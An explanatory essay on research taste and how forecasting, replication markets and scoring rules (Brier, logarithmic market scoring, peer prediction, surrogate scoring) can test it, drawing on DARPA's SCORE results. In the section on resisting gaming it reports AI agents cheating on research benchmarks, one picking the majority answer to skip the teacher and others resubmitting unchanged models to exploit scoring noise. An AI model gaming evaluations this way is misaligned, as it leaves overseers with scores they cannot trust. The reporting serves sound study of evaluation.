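# Forecasting and Replication Markets as Tests of Research Taste

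## What research taste is and what scoring it would require

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems, experiments and claims are worth pursuing or believing before the results are in. Scientists recognise it in good colleagues but find it hard to teach and harder to grade. Forecasting offers an indirect way to grade it. A person or an AI system predicts something about a piece of research, and the prediction is scored once the outcome is known. In a replication market, for example, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a published finding holds up in a new test on new data. The price of a contract serves as the traders' joint estimate of the probability that the finding will hold up. Whether skill at such predictions counts as taste depends on how one defines taste.

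Definitions of research taste differ mainly in how much of the research process they cover. *Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021) defines it as roughly the ability to choose good problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) adds experiment design and the interpretation of results, but leaves out implementation, which means writing code and getting experiments to run. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) includes judging what to read. Much of the recent interest in research taste comes from AI research, where agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) now do a good deal of the implementation. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites an assessment in which METR, an evaluation organisation, found no evidence that any of four leading AI laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas.

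Research taste involves three abilities, which are worth separating because a test of one may be a poor measure of the others. The first is choosing problems, which is what most people mean by the term. A doctoral student, for example, may have to choose between an idea that is almost sure to give a small result and one that could open up a subject or come to nothing. The second is designing and interpreting experiments. An agronomist testing a new fertiliser plants treated and untreated rows in the same field, because a comparison with last year's harvest would mix up the effects of the fertiliser and the weather, and then notices that the treated rows are nearer the river, which could also affect their yield. The third is judging whether a claim will hold, which is a reader's skill as much as an experimenter's. A teacher reads that a ten-minute writing exercise raises exam marks, but doubts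 that the effect would appear again because the evidence comes from one class of thirty.

### Why taste is hard to score

According to Olah, the difficulty is that properly testing a research idea often takes months, so researchers get feedback on their choices only a few times a year. Wider recognition takes longer. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, object to citation counts because citations arrive years after the choice and reflect prestige and visibility more than the quality of the work.

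Most research ideas are never tried, so they have no outcome to score. Olah estimates that researchers have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try. Even if the student's chosen project succeeds, it may have been the wrong choice, because the rejected project might have done better and nobody will ever know. Kanke avoided this problem on a small scale by having AI agents propose and rank five short experiments at a time, and then attempting every one, including the lowest-ranked. This is feasible when each experiment is limited to 45 minutes on a single graphics processor, but not for projects that take a whole doctorate.

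Experts disagree, which makes their judgment an imperfect fallback for scoring research taste. Trehan and Chopra showed people a summary of a machine-learning project with two possible next steps, one that the project's authors had recommended and one from a similar paper. Ten participants made 95 choices and picked the authors' step 61% of the time. This figure is a pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which a judge picks the item marked as better in the answer key. Guessing would give 50%, so 61% is only modestly better than chance, and the sample is small. Trehan and Chopra also tested AI models, which scored 45% to 67.5%, but these scores are not comparable with the human 61%. The models saw each pair in both orders, and agreement counted only when a model chose the authors' step both times, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reported considerably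 higher agreement when the task was to rank proposals that addressed the same research question. The human baseline was 83.1% of pairs and the closest AI judge reached 80.5%, although the human baseline for picking out the single best proposal was only 70%.

Experts may be wrong even when they agree. Kanke recounts two studies by Si and colleagues. Reviewers first rated language models' research ideas as more novel than human experts' ideas, but the models' advantage disappeared after researchers carried out the ideas.

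### Research with a crisp measure

Most of these difficulties are smaller for research problems that have a built-in score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. It calls a task fuzzy when there are no clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

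In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, showed how far AI agents can get on the crisp kind. The work came out of a fellowship programme at the AI developer Anthropic. The agents had to correct ten alignment failures, that is, ways in which a language model departs from what its makers intend. Deception is one, and so is sycophancy, which means giving way to a user's belief instead of holding to the truth. Public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) already measure each failure, and for each benchmark the score is the share of the possible improvement that a training method achieves:

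closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. Because a geometric mean multiplies its terms, a method that leaves even one benchmark unchanged scores zero overall. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and read the score.

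The human baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, all of whom had already written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and they supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers had one attempt each while the agents learned from every result, and the agents' figure is inflated because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements. On deception, Anthropic's own summary of the study reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20%, but the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

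In a comparison that bears more directly on taste, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets reached similar scores. This suggests that a good starting point helps little when the next attempt takes only half an hour. It doesn't show that human ideas are worthless, because the agents could abandon the human idea after a fair try and all of them had read the same survey of earlier work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an account of an earlier study, had already raised the possibility that a large number of cheap experiments might make up for missing taste.

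*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that in safety research generally, people can delegate the work of raising a number, but they still have to decide which numbers are worth raising and why. The earlier Anthropic study illustrates this. Its agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, and they were scored on how much of the performance gap between the two the strong model recovered. Two human researchers reached 23% in seven days, and the agents reached 97% after five more days. Anthropic then tried the agents' best method on a production model and saw no statistically significant improvement. The company thinks this may reflect the limits of an early trial, which tested a single idea with a simple scoring method, but it also acknowledges that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

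### When human judgment is the only measure

The decision about which research to do has no such score. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, count steering a body of research among the "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which human judgment is systematically flawed, not merely divided. They argue that an AI system trained on human approval learns to produce work that looks right to its reviewers. This does no harm where the reviewers judge well, but where they judge badly, training removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss. The remaining errors are then the ones that further human review is least likely to catch.

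Human science has the same weakness in a milder form. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, without evidence for it, and experiments eventually showed they were wrong. Bowkis and colleagues expect such correction to work less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology. They do not think the safety of very advanced AI can depend on it at all, because developers might act on a mistaken verdict before anyone found the mistake.

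Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about much of this research. Much alignment research looks to Carlsmith like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating even without a single number to maximise. Conceptual work is harder to evaluate because evaluation comes down to "just thinking about it". The disagreement is about how much research is like this. Neither side disputes that judgment is safer where facts can correct it. To provide such facts, Bowkis and colleagues propose using completed research projects whose results are too recent to have appeared in an AI system's training data. These projects contain hard judgment calls, and the answers are already known.

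### Checkable proxies

That proposal is an example of a checkable proxy, a question whose answer someone can later look up or measure and which stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. A checkable proxy needs a question asked now, an outcome that something other than the judge fixes later, and a rule that scores the judge's answer against that outcome. The outcome has to come later because a judge who has already seen it may be remembering instead of judging, which is why Trehan and Chopra took their projects from papers that appeared after the AI models' training data ended. It also has to be independent, since a judge who decides the outcome can always turn out to be right. Olah recommends an exercise that meets much of this definition, in which a beginner lists research ideas, a respected mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss the ideas on which they differ.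 The ratings come within the hour, but they reflect only the mentor's taste.

The outcomes in use fall into three families, and each suits a different ability.

Replications test how well people judge claims. A forecaster reads a published finding and estimates the probability that repeating the study on new data will succeed, which usually means finding a statistically significant effect in the original direction. DARPA, the American defence research agency, collected such forecasts in its SCORE programme. The outcome does not depend on anyone's opinion of the finding, but it does not show whether the finding is important, since trivial findings can replicate too.

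Later assessment by experts or the research community comes closest to testing the choice of problems. The outcome may be a journal's decision or, as in the TASTE benchmark, experts' preference between safety research proposals. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) treats citations as the community's judgment and describes a model trained to predict it. Zhong and colleagues compared AI agents' ideas with what human researchers went on to propose, and found that the agents reached about 18% of the human level in matching those ideas. All these methods score taste against other people's taste, which may reflect fashion and prestige.

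The result of an experiment or a score on a benchmark tests design and interpretation. Jaffe and Sherburn let an AI model decide which experiments to run while a separate agent wrote all the code, and measured how much compute the model needed to match a human expert. Such results are objective, but they are available only for problems with quick, clear feedback, which Jaffe and Sherburn say their own tasks have. On those problems, many quick attempts can also substitute for good judgment.

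A percentage of correct forecasts means little without the base rate, the share of cases in which the event happens. If 60 of 100 findings replicate, a person who always answers "yes" is right 60% of the time without reading any of the papers. In Kanke's study, each agent set a threshold in advance that its experiment had to pass. Among the sound experiments, 25% of those from two OpenAI models passed, compared with 52% of those from two Anthropic models; the OpenAI models usually set a stricter statistical bar. A forecaster who always answered "no" would be right 75% of the time on the OpenAI experiments and 48% of the time on the Anthropic ones, so 70% accuracy would be poor on the first group and respectable on the second.

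A proxy must also pass two tests before its score can count as evidence of taste. One is validity, the degree to which a score measures the quality its users care about. Trehan and Chopra found that in 64 of their 80 pairs, the authors' next step resembled the project description more closely than the alternative did. A rule that always picked the more similar text would therefore score 80%, higher than every AI model they tried, without any understanding of the research. Forecasting raises a harder validity question, which is whether people who forecast well also choose good research.

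The other test is whether the measure resists gaming, where someone raises a score without improving the quality it stands for. Even clearly defined measures can be gamed. In the earlier Anthropic study, an agent working on mathematics problems found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and skipped the weak teacher. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts they monitored. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score from noise in the scoring.

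## How forecasts are scored, and what to do when no result arrives

A poorly designed scoring rule lets forecasters improve their expected scores by misstating what they believe. Suppose a contest penalizes forecasters by the distance between forecast and outcome, so that a forecast of 70% loses 0.3 points if a finding replicates and 0.7 points if it fails. Someone who believes the chance of replication is 70% expects to lose 0.42 points by saying so, but only 0.3 by forecasting 100%. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true belief.

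### The Brier score

The proper rule most often used in replication forecasting is the Brier score, which squares the distance before averaging it over all the forecasts. With outcomes coded 1 for success and 0 for failure, a forecast p costs (1 − p)² if the finding replicates and p² if it does not, and a lower score is better. To see why the rule is proper, let q be the probability that a forecaster really believes and p the one the forecaster reports. The expected loss is

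q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The final term does not depend on the report. The squared term before it is zero only when p = q, so an honest report gives the smallest expected loss. The forecaster who believes 70% now expects to lose 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. One who always says 75% or 25%, and is on the right side three times in four, loses 0.0625 on each correct call and 0.5625 on each wrong one, for an average of 0.1875. If the same forecaster had said 100% and 0% instead, the average would be 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time.

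The rule is easy to turn into a payment. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes...*, Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021) asked researchers whether experiments in a separate DARPA programme on social science would support 22 hypotheses. They then picked one participant and one hypothesis at random and paid $100 × (1 − squared error). A forecast of 70% would earn $91 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and $51 if it did not. Honest forecasts maximise the expected payment, but a cautious participant may still shade forecasts towards 50% to narrow the gap between the two payments, and a participant with a stake in the theory may care more about the theory than about $100.

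Frongillo and Waggoner point out in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* that proper scoring rules are the same mathematical objects as the loss functions that machine learning models are trained to minimize. A rule that rewards people for reporting honest probabilities can therefore also train a model to produce them.

### What a good score is made of

A single Brier score mixes the difficulty of the questions with two different skills. Take 80 findings, of which 40 replicate, and a forecaster who says 75% for half of them and 25% for the rest. Thirty of the first group replicate and ten of the second. The score splits into three components:

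Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate r and equals r(1 − r), which is 0.25 here. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster separated successes from failures, as the average squared distance between each group's success rate and the base rate. Both groups' success rates are 0.25 away from the base rate of 0.5, so discrimination is 0.0625. Calibration error is the average squared distance between the forecast probability and each group's success rate. It is zero here because 75% of the first group and 25% of the second replicated, matching the forecasts. The score is therefore 0.25 − 0.0625 + 0 = 0.1875, as before.

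The table adds three other forecasters. Two of them sort the findings into the same groups but attach different numbers to them.

| Forecasts | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | – | 0.5 |
| 75% or 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.1875 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 85% or 35% (too optimistic) | 0.0625 | 0.01 | 0.1975 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 95% or 5% (too confident) | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.2275 | 75% | 0.75 |

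Discrimination is the closest of the three components to taste. The overconfident forecaster knows as much about the findings as the calibrated one and differs only in stating probabilities that are too extreme, which someone else can often correct afterwards. Such corrections can go too far. Replication Markets, one of two teams that collected human forecasts for SCORE, found that its prices averaged about 50%, while separate markets on overall replication rates implied about 45%. Gordon (2021) reports in *Estimating credibility of science claims* that the team's planned adjustment would have lowered the average to 35% because it applied several overlapping corrections. The team changed the formula before the sixth round of trading.

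Uncertainty makes Brier scores hard to compare across sets of questions. If 90% of findings replicate, a person who always says 90% scores 0.09. That looks far better than 0.1875, but the person has shown no ability to tell which findings will replicate.

Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, is easier to explain than the Brier score but discards more information, because a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen finding that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that failed, with ties counting half. In the example, the forecaster puts the successful finding in the higher group and the failed one in the lower group 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the time. Ties make up another 37.5%, and adding half of that brings the AUC to 0.75. AUC is similar to pairwise accuracy,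 but uses replication results in place of an expert's preference. Forecasts of 2% and 1% instead of 75% and 25% would give the same AUC but a much worse Brier score.

The right measure depends on the decision. A funder who can afford to recheck ten findings out of a hundred needs them ranked correctly, while someone deciding whether to build on a single finding needs a well-calibrated probability. SCORE's evaluators chose to measure ranking. Gordon describes their main measure as a slightly modified version of the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney U statistic. The standard version takes every pair of one successful and one failed replication and counts the pairs that a forecaster ranked correctly. Dividing that count by the total number of pairs gives the AUC.

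### From a bet to a probability

Scoring rules assess each forecaster separately, while betting can combine many people's judgments into a single number. Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, proposed using betting for science. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that academics earn rewards mainly for "telling a good story, rather than for being right". The idea had a precedent from around 1651, when chemical physicians whom the medical schools had shut out challenged their rivals to a bet of 300 florins. The two sides would divide several hundred poor patients by lot, treat half each and count the funerals.

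In Hanson's scheme, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One reads "$10 if rain Monday" and the other "$10 if not rain Monday". The bank takes no risk, since exactly one will pay $10. People then trade the coupons separately. If the first sells for $3.20, the market's estimate of the chance of rain is 32%. Anyone who thinks the chance is 40% values the coupon at $4 and has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, and anyone who thinks it is 20% has a reason to sell.

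Replacing "rain" with "continental drift" turns the coupon into a bet on a theory. Alfred Wegener, who published the theory in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, could have offered a small bet at odds implying a 20% chance that he would be proved right. Geologists who called the idea impossible would have had to bet against it or leave those odds unchallenged.

Hanson expected such markets to reward the choice of research as well as the forecast. In one invented story, a foundation subsidises a market on the mass of the neutrino instead of choosing a laboratory to measure it. A laboratory works out that the measurement would cost about $300,000, makes it in secret, bets on the result, publishes, and sells its bets for a gain of $400,000 once everyone else is convinced. It profits because it saw which experiment would change people's minds. Hanson also came close to proposing a test of research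 taste when he suggested computing a reputation score from each person's public trades, which he thought might one day compete with publication counts in evaluating researchers.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Many scientific questions would interest only a handful of traders, who might wait a long time for someone to take the other side of a bet. To address this, Hanson proposed in 1990 a subsidised automatic market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) developed this into the market scoring rule, which works as an ordinary scoring rule when there are few traders and as a market maker when there are many.

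The market has a single current forecast, which anyone may replace. When the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of their forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. On average, traders gain by improving the forecast and lose by worsening it. The intermediate scores cancel, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the last and first forecasts, however many people traded.

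The version in common use scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, favours it partly because a bet on one event, given a second event, leaves the estimated probability of the second event alone. For a yes-or-no question, a trader who moves the price from p₀ to p₁ receives

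b × ln(p₁ / p₀) if the finding replicates
b × ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) if it does not

where ln is the natural logarithm and b sets the size of the stakes. Moving the price from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore gains 0.34b if the trader is right and loses 0.51b if the trader is wrong. A trader who believes 70% expects a gain of about 0.082b from this move. Stopping at 0.6 would bring an expected 0.061b and going on to 0.8 only 0.054b, so it pays to stop at one's own belief. As *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) notes, the argument assumes a trader who is neutral about risk and thinks only about the current trade. Someone who plans to trade again later may prefer to hold information back.

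Traders do not see logarithms on the screen. They buy and sell shares that pay 1 point if the answer turns out to be Yes, or if it turns out to be No, and the program sets the price of a Yes share from the number of shares it has sold:

price of Yes = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

Y and N are the numbers of Yes and No shares outstanding. When they are equal, the price is 0.5. With b = 100, a trader must buy about 85 Yes shares to raise the price to 0.7. Each share costs slightly more than the last, and the total is 51 points. If the finding replicates, the shares pay 85 points and the trader gains 34, which is the 0.34b in the formula.

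The parameter b controls liquidity, meaning how much trading it takes to move the price. With b = 10, the same move would cost about 5 points, so one opinionated trader could swing the market cheaply. A larger b makes the price harder to move but exposes the sponsor to a larger loss. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) shows that the sponsor of a market that opens at 0.5 can lose at most b × ln 2, or about 0.69b.

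Replication Markets used this mechanism with b = 100 and logarithms to base 2 instead of natural ones, which only enlarges the stakes. A trader who moved a price from 0.5 to 0.7 gained 48.5 points if the claim replicated and lost 73.7 if it didn't. Participants received 300 points for each monthly round of about 300 claims, plus a bonus of up to 30% for regular activity, so one such move used up about a quarter of the basic allowance. Traders therefore had to concentrate on the claims where they thought the price was most wrong.

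Two details of the design affect what its prices mean. Gordon lists starting prices of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, rather than 0.5. These depended on the original study's p-value (the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect), and claims with the smallest p-values started highest. A claim that nobody traded would keep its starting price, which might be quite accurate even though no trader had looked at the paper. Final prices should therefore be compared with starting prices, as the team planned to do. Participants also lost any points they had not invested by the end of a round. This weakens the argument for stopping once the price matches one's own belief, because a poor bet is worth more than an expired point. But with 300 claims to choose from, most traders could probably find a better use for their points than pushing a price past their own belief.

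Replication Markets used the last price as a forecast and also averaged each price over the second half of the trading period, giving more weight to prices that lasted longer. It did this because, in earlier replication markets, 95% of the reduction in error had come within 31 hours, or about 56 trades, and later trading seemed to add mostly noise.

### Surveys and structured groups

A survey is simpler than a market, because each person gives a probability in private and the organisers average the answers. For each batch of ten claims, Replication Markets ran a one-week survey and then a two-week market. Averaging gives careful readers and guessers equal weight, whereas in a market people can bet more points on views they hold strongly. In the studies that Gordon pooled, markets forecast replications slightly better than surveys.

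Organisers can also weight survey answers. One of the team's formulas gave more weight to people whose answers varied more from claim to claim, because such people had tended to forecast better. Someone who answered 50% every time would get no weight. Organisers can use the formula without knowing any outcomes, but it would also favour a participant who gave extreme answers at random.

The other SCORE team that worked with human forecasters, repliCATS, used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Participants work in small groups. Each person first reads the claim and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible probabilities and a best estimate. The group then sees everyone's estimates and discusses the reasons behind them. Afterwards each member makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. Nobody has to agree with the group,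 which reduces the pressure to defer to a confident or senior member.

The protocol gives members information that a price leaves out. If one member notices that a study's control group had different instructions, the others learn why the forecast should fall, whereas traders would see only that the price had fallen. The discussion also makes the second estimates less independent, so five people who agree after talking provide less evidence than five who agree without talking. The first estimate is a better test of an individual's taste because the second partly reflects the other members' influence.

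### When most claims never get a test

All of these scores need outcomes, and replications are expensive. In the comments under *You are invited to join Replication Markets*, a recruitment notice from 2019, a member of the project estimated that a full replication costs about $10,000 and a forecast about $660. SCORE had some 3,000 claims to forecast. In *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020) expected about 5% of them to be tested by replication.

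If forecasters can guess which 5% of claims will be tested, they will concentrate on those and neglect the rest. The remedy is to choose claims at random, with known probabilities, and divide each score by the claim's probability of being tested. A claim with a probability of 0.05 then counts 20 times if it is tested and not at all otherwise, so its expected contribution is 0.05 × 20 = 1 times its score, the same as if every claim were tested. When every claim has the same chance, this weighting only changes the size of the stakes. It affects where forecasters direct their effort when the chances differ. A claim with a 50% chance of being tested gets a weight of 2 and one with a 2% chance gets a weight of 50, so attention to either is worth the same.

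Hanson had described a similar device in 1990 under the name "audit lottery". If a market holds $10 and can spend only a tenth of it on a judge who charges $5, the organisers gamble the whole $10 for a chance at $50. If they win, every bet grows fivefold and a tenth of the $50 pays the judge. If they lose, all the bets become worthless and nobody needs a judge.

In Replication Markets, both Yes and No shares in an untested claim paid nothing. The team set aside about $900 for each claim it expected to be tested, so the money for a whole round went to the few claims with results, although individual payoffs were not multiplied by 20. Gordon calls this equivalent to a market with a simple random rule for choosing what to test. That is true only if traders could not guess which claims would be tested. The team planned to check this by asking participants which claims were more likely than average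 to be chosen, and by comparing how many shares they held in tested and untested claims.

Random testing gives the right score on average, but a very noisy one for any individual. If 5% of claims are tested, a person who forecasts 40 claims can expect two of them to be tested, and has a 13% chance that none will be. Each tested claim has a weight of 20, so one unlucky claim could ruin a good forecaster's score. The method is much better suited to comparing large groups, or AI models that can forecast every claim, than to assessing one researcher's judgment.

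### Letting the price choose the test

Forecasts can suggest where a replication would be most useful, so choosing at random which claims to replicate can look wasteful. In *Replication Markets*, Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) hoped that forecasts would eventually direct scarce replication money, for instance towards claims with low scores. They also warned that traders have a reason to distort prices once those prices decide what gets tested.

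Suppose a laboratory can run only one replication and will test whichever of two claims has the lower price. Claim A is priced at 0.5 and claim B at 0.6. A trader has good evidence that A would replicate with probability 0.9, and has no opinion about B. If the trader honestly moves A to 0.9, the laboratory tests B, the market on A never pays, and the trader earns nothing from the evidence. If the trader stops at 0.59, the laboratory tests A and the trader expects to gain about 0.13b. The price of A is then 0.59, even though the best-informed trader in the market puts its probability at 0.9.

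A decision market removes this incentive by choosing which claim to test partly at random. The laboratory might test the lower-priced claim with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, then multiply payoffs on the tested claim by the inverse of its probability, 1/0.9 or 10. A trader's expected payoff then doesn't depend on how likely the test is. The trader expects about 0.37b from moving A's price to 0.9, even though this makes a test of A unlikely, and still only 0.13b from stopping at 0.59.

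To keep forecasts honest, the laboratory must sometimes test the claim it finds less interesting. Traders also face larger losses. If the laboratory tests A after the price has risen to 0.9 and the replication fails, the trader loses about 16b. This loss grows as the chance of a test shrinks, so a laboratory that wants to follow the prices closely needs traders who can cover very large bets.

Liu and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AI research conferences, where forecasts might help organisers decide which papers to reject early or check first. If the forecast affects whether anyone checks the paper, the payoffs need the same correction.

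### Scoring without any outcome

Even when a claim is tested, the result may not arrive for a year or more, and participants lose interest in the meantime. Some methods avoid the wait by scoring each person's forecasts against other participants' forecasts. The scores then depend on the participants' own judgments, which a checkable proxy was supposed to avoid, so each method needs assumptions to compensate.

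The crudest version pays people for agreeing with each other. If 90% of claims in a field are sound and readers' impressions are right 80% of the time, a reader whose impression is that a claim is unsound should still think it 69% likely to be sound, and should expect another reader to call it sound with probability 62%. A reader paid only for agreement therefore does better to say "sound" despite that impression.

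Peer prediction corrects for this by treating each report as a forecast of what another reader will say, and scoring that forecast with a proper rule. In the example, the report "doubtful" becomes a forecast of 62% that the other reader will say "sound", and "sound" becomes a forecast of 78%. The doubter believes 62%, so the honest report now has the best expected Brier score.

The method works only if the organiser knows the 90% and the 80%, the readers hold the same beliefs, and the other reader is honest. If everyone else says "sound" whatever they believe, the best reply is also "sound", with a Brier loss of 0.05 against 0.15 for "doubtful". Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, cite experiments in which participants settled into such dishonest patterns more often than into the honest one. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) argues against assuming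 that people who have seen the same evidence end up with the same beliefs, and reports no known setting where this is reasonable. Its own method assumes instead that people start with the same beliefs and change them in a restricted way after their observations.

The Bayesian truth serum scores answers without needing a known result. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer, and an answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of readers say that a finding will replicate, but the average prediction was 25%. The answer "will replicate" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, while the majority's answer scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares. People who hold a view should treat it as evidence that others hold it too, so they should expect everyone else to underestimate how common it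 is. This requires a large group of honest respondents who share the same starting beliefs and update them consistently. A minority can then outscore the majority, whether it has inside knowledge or a shared delusion.

Replication Markets borrowed from this method. Its survey asked for the probability that a claim would replicate and then for the share of participants who would put that probability above 50%. The team doubled the average answer to the first question and subtracted the average answer to the second. With averages of 40% and 25%, the adjusted probability is 55%, which moves the forecast from below 50% to above it. Because the adjustment subtracts a share of people from a probability, it is a rule of thumb that lacks the original method's guarantees.

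### Surrogate scoring rules

Surrogate scoring rules, which Liu and Chen devised, start from a different situation. The true outcome is unavailable, but there is a noisy substitute for it whose error rates are known. Let e₁ be the chance that the substitute shows failure when the finding would really replicate, and e₀ the chance that it shows success when the finding would really fail. If S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) are the ordinary scores of a forecast p after a success and a failure, the surrogate scores are

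if the substitute shows success: [(1 − e₀) × S(p, 1) − e₁ × S(p, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)
if it shows failure: [(1 − e₁) × S(p, 0) − e₀ × S(p, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

A forecast of 70% has a Brier score of 0.09 after a success and 0.49 after a failure. If both error rates are 20%, the surrogate score is −0.043 when the substitute shows success and 0.623 when it shows failure. For a finding that would replicate, the substitute shows success 80% of the time, so the average surrogate score is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09, the same as the Brier score if the true result were known. The same calculation gives 0.49 for a finding that would fail.

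A single surrogate score means little, since it can be negative, which is impossible for a real Brier score. The noise grows quickly as the substitute gets worse. With error rates of 40%, the two scores become −0.71 and 1.29, and the average takes many more claims to stabilize.

When there are no outcomes, the organiser has to use other participants' answers instead and estimate their error rates. Liu and Chen do this from how often participants agree. Suppose 60% of claims would replicate, and readers say "yes" to 80% of those and to 30% of the others. Overall they say "yes" 60% of the time. Two readers of the same claim both say "yes" 42% of the time, and three all do so 32% of the time. If they said "yes" at random 60% of the time, the figures would be 36% and 22%. The extra agreement comes from what the readers know about the claims, and the organiser can work out both error rates from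 the three observed figures. The organiser also needs outside information on whether most claims are true or false. Without it, the same answers could come from honest readers, or from readers who all said the opposite of what they thought in a world where the true and false claims were swapped.

Honest reporting is then the best strategy whatever the others do, provided that their reports carry some information. If everyone says "yes" to everything, the estimated error rates show that the reports carry no information, and everyone scores zero. The guarantee requires many claims and many participants, and each person's strategy and error rates must stay the same across claims. Liu and Chen prove that if people can change strategy from claim to claim, no method that works without outcomes can make honesty strictly the best choice regardless of what others do.

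The assumption most likely to fail is that readers make their mistakes independently. If they all trust studies from famous laboratories, they will agree on those studies far more than chance would allow, and the calculation will treat their shared bias as knowledge. A reader who rightly distrusted famous laboratories would then get a worse surrogate score than the rest. Research taste often consists in seeing that a common opinion is wrong, so the method is least reliable in the cases that matter most for testing taste.

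Surrogate scores have done fairly well when checked against known outcomes. On seven sets of human judgments, Liu and Chen found that the scores ranked reports much as scores based on the truth did. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used such peer-based scores to weight forecasters, and the combined forecasts became more accurate across 14 datasets.

Replication Markets used surrogate scores to pay its survey participants every month. The top four participants in each batch of ten claims received $80, $40, $20 and $20. Prizes for rank weaken the incentive to forecast honestly, because a participant who needs to finish in the top four may do better with a few bold forecasts than with ten sensible ones. The team also used the scores to choose whose forecasts to combine. For each claim, it averaged the answers of the top 10% of participants, or of the top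 five if 10% was fewer than five people.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged that without outcomes they could not say whether the scores had identified the real experts, so they relied on agreement between the survey and the market. In a preliminary round about the replication rates of whole fields and periods, Gordon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.935 between market prices and a forecast built from surrogate scores. The plain survey average correlated more closely with the market, at 0.957, so surrogate scoring brought no visible gain. Many of the same people had taken part in both the survey and the market, and could have made the same mistakes in each.

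Two forecasts can also be highly correlated but predict very different replication rates. A second version of the surrogate forecast had a correlation of 0.963 with the market, but it predicted an overall replication rate of 31%, while the market predicted 47%. Only replications could show which was closer, and the pandemic had delayed those until after Gordon finished the thesis in 2021.

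## People predicting whether published findings replicate

SCORE published its main replication results in April 2026, which allowed forecasts to be checked against outcomes instead of against each other. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) used new data to retest 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. About half of the claims replicated, but the exact share depends on the criterion for replication.

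### What counts as a successful replication

Under the main criterion, which is the usual one, a replication succeeds if it finds a significant effect (p < 0.05) with the same pattern as in the original study. For example, if the original study found that praise raised test scores, a replication in which praise significantly lowered them is a failure. By this criterion, 151 of the 274 claims (55%) replicated.

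Some papers supplied several claims. If each paper counts equally, the success rate falls from 55% to 49%. Another 40% of papers showed no significant effect when replicated, and 10% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The choice between the two rates depends on whether claims from the same paper succeed or fail together. If they always do, five claims from one paper provide no more evidence than one.

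Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other criteria, and the success rate across all 13 ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate came from checking whether the original effect fell inside the replication's confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that fit the new data reasonably well. The highest came from combining the old and new results and testing whether the combined effect was significant. That criterion favours success because the combined effect includes the original result, and every original result in the sample was positive.

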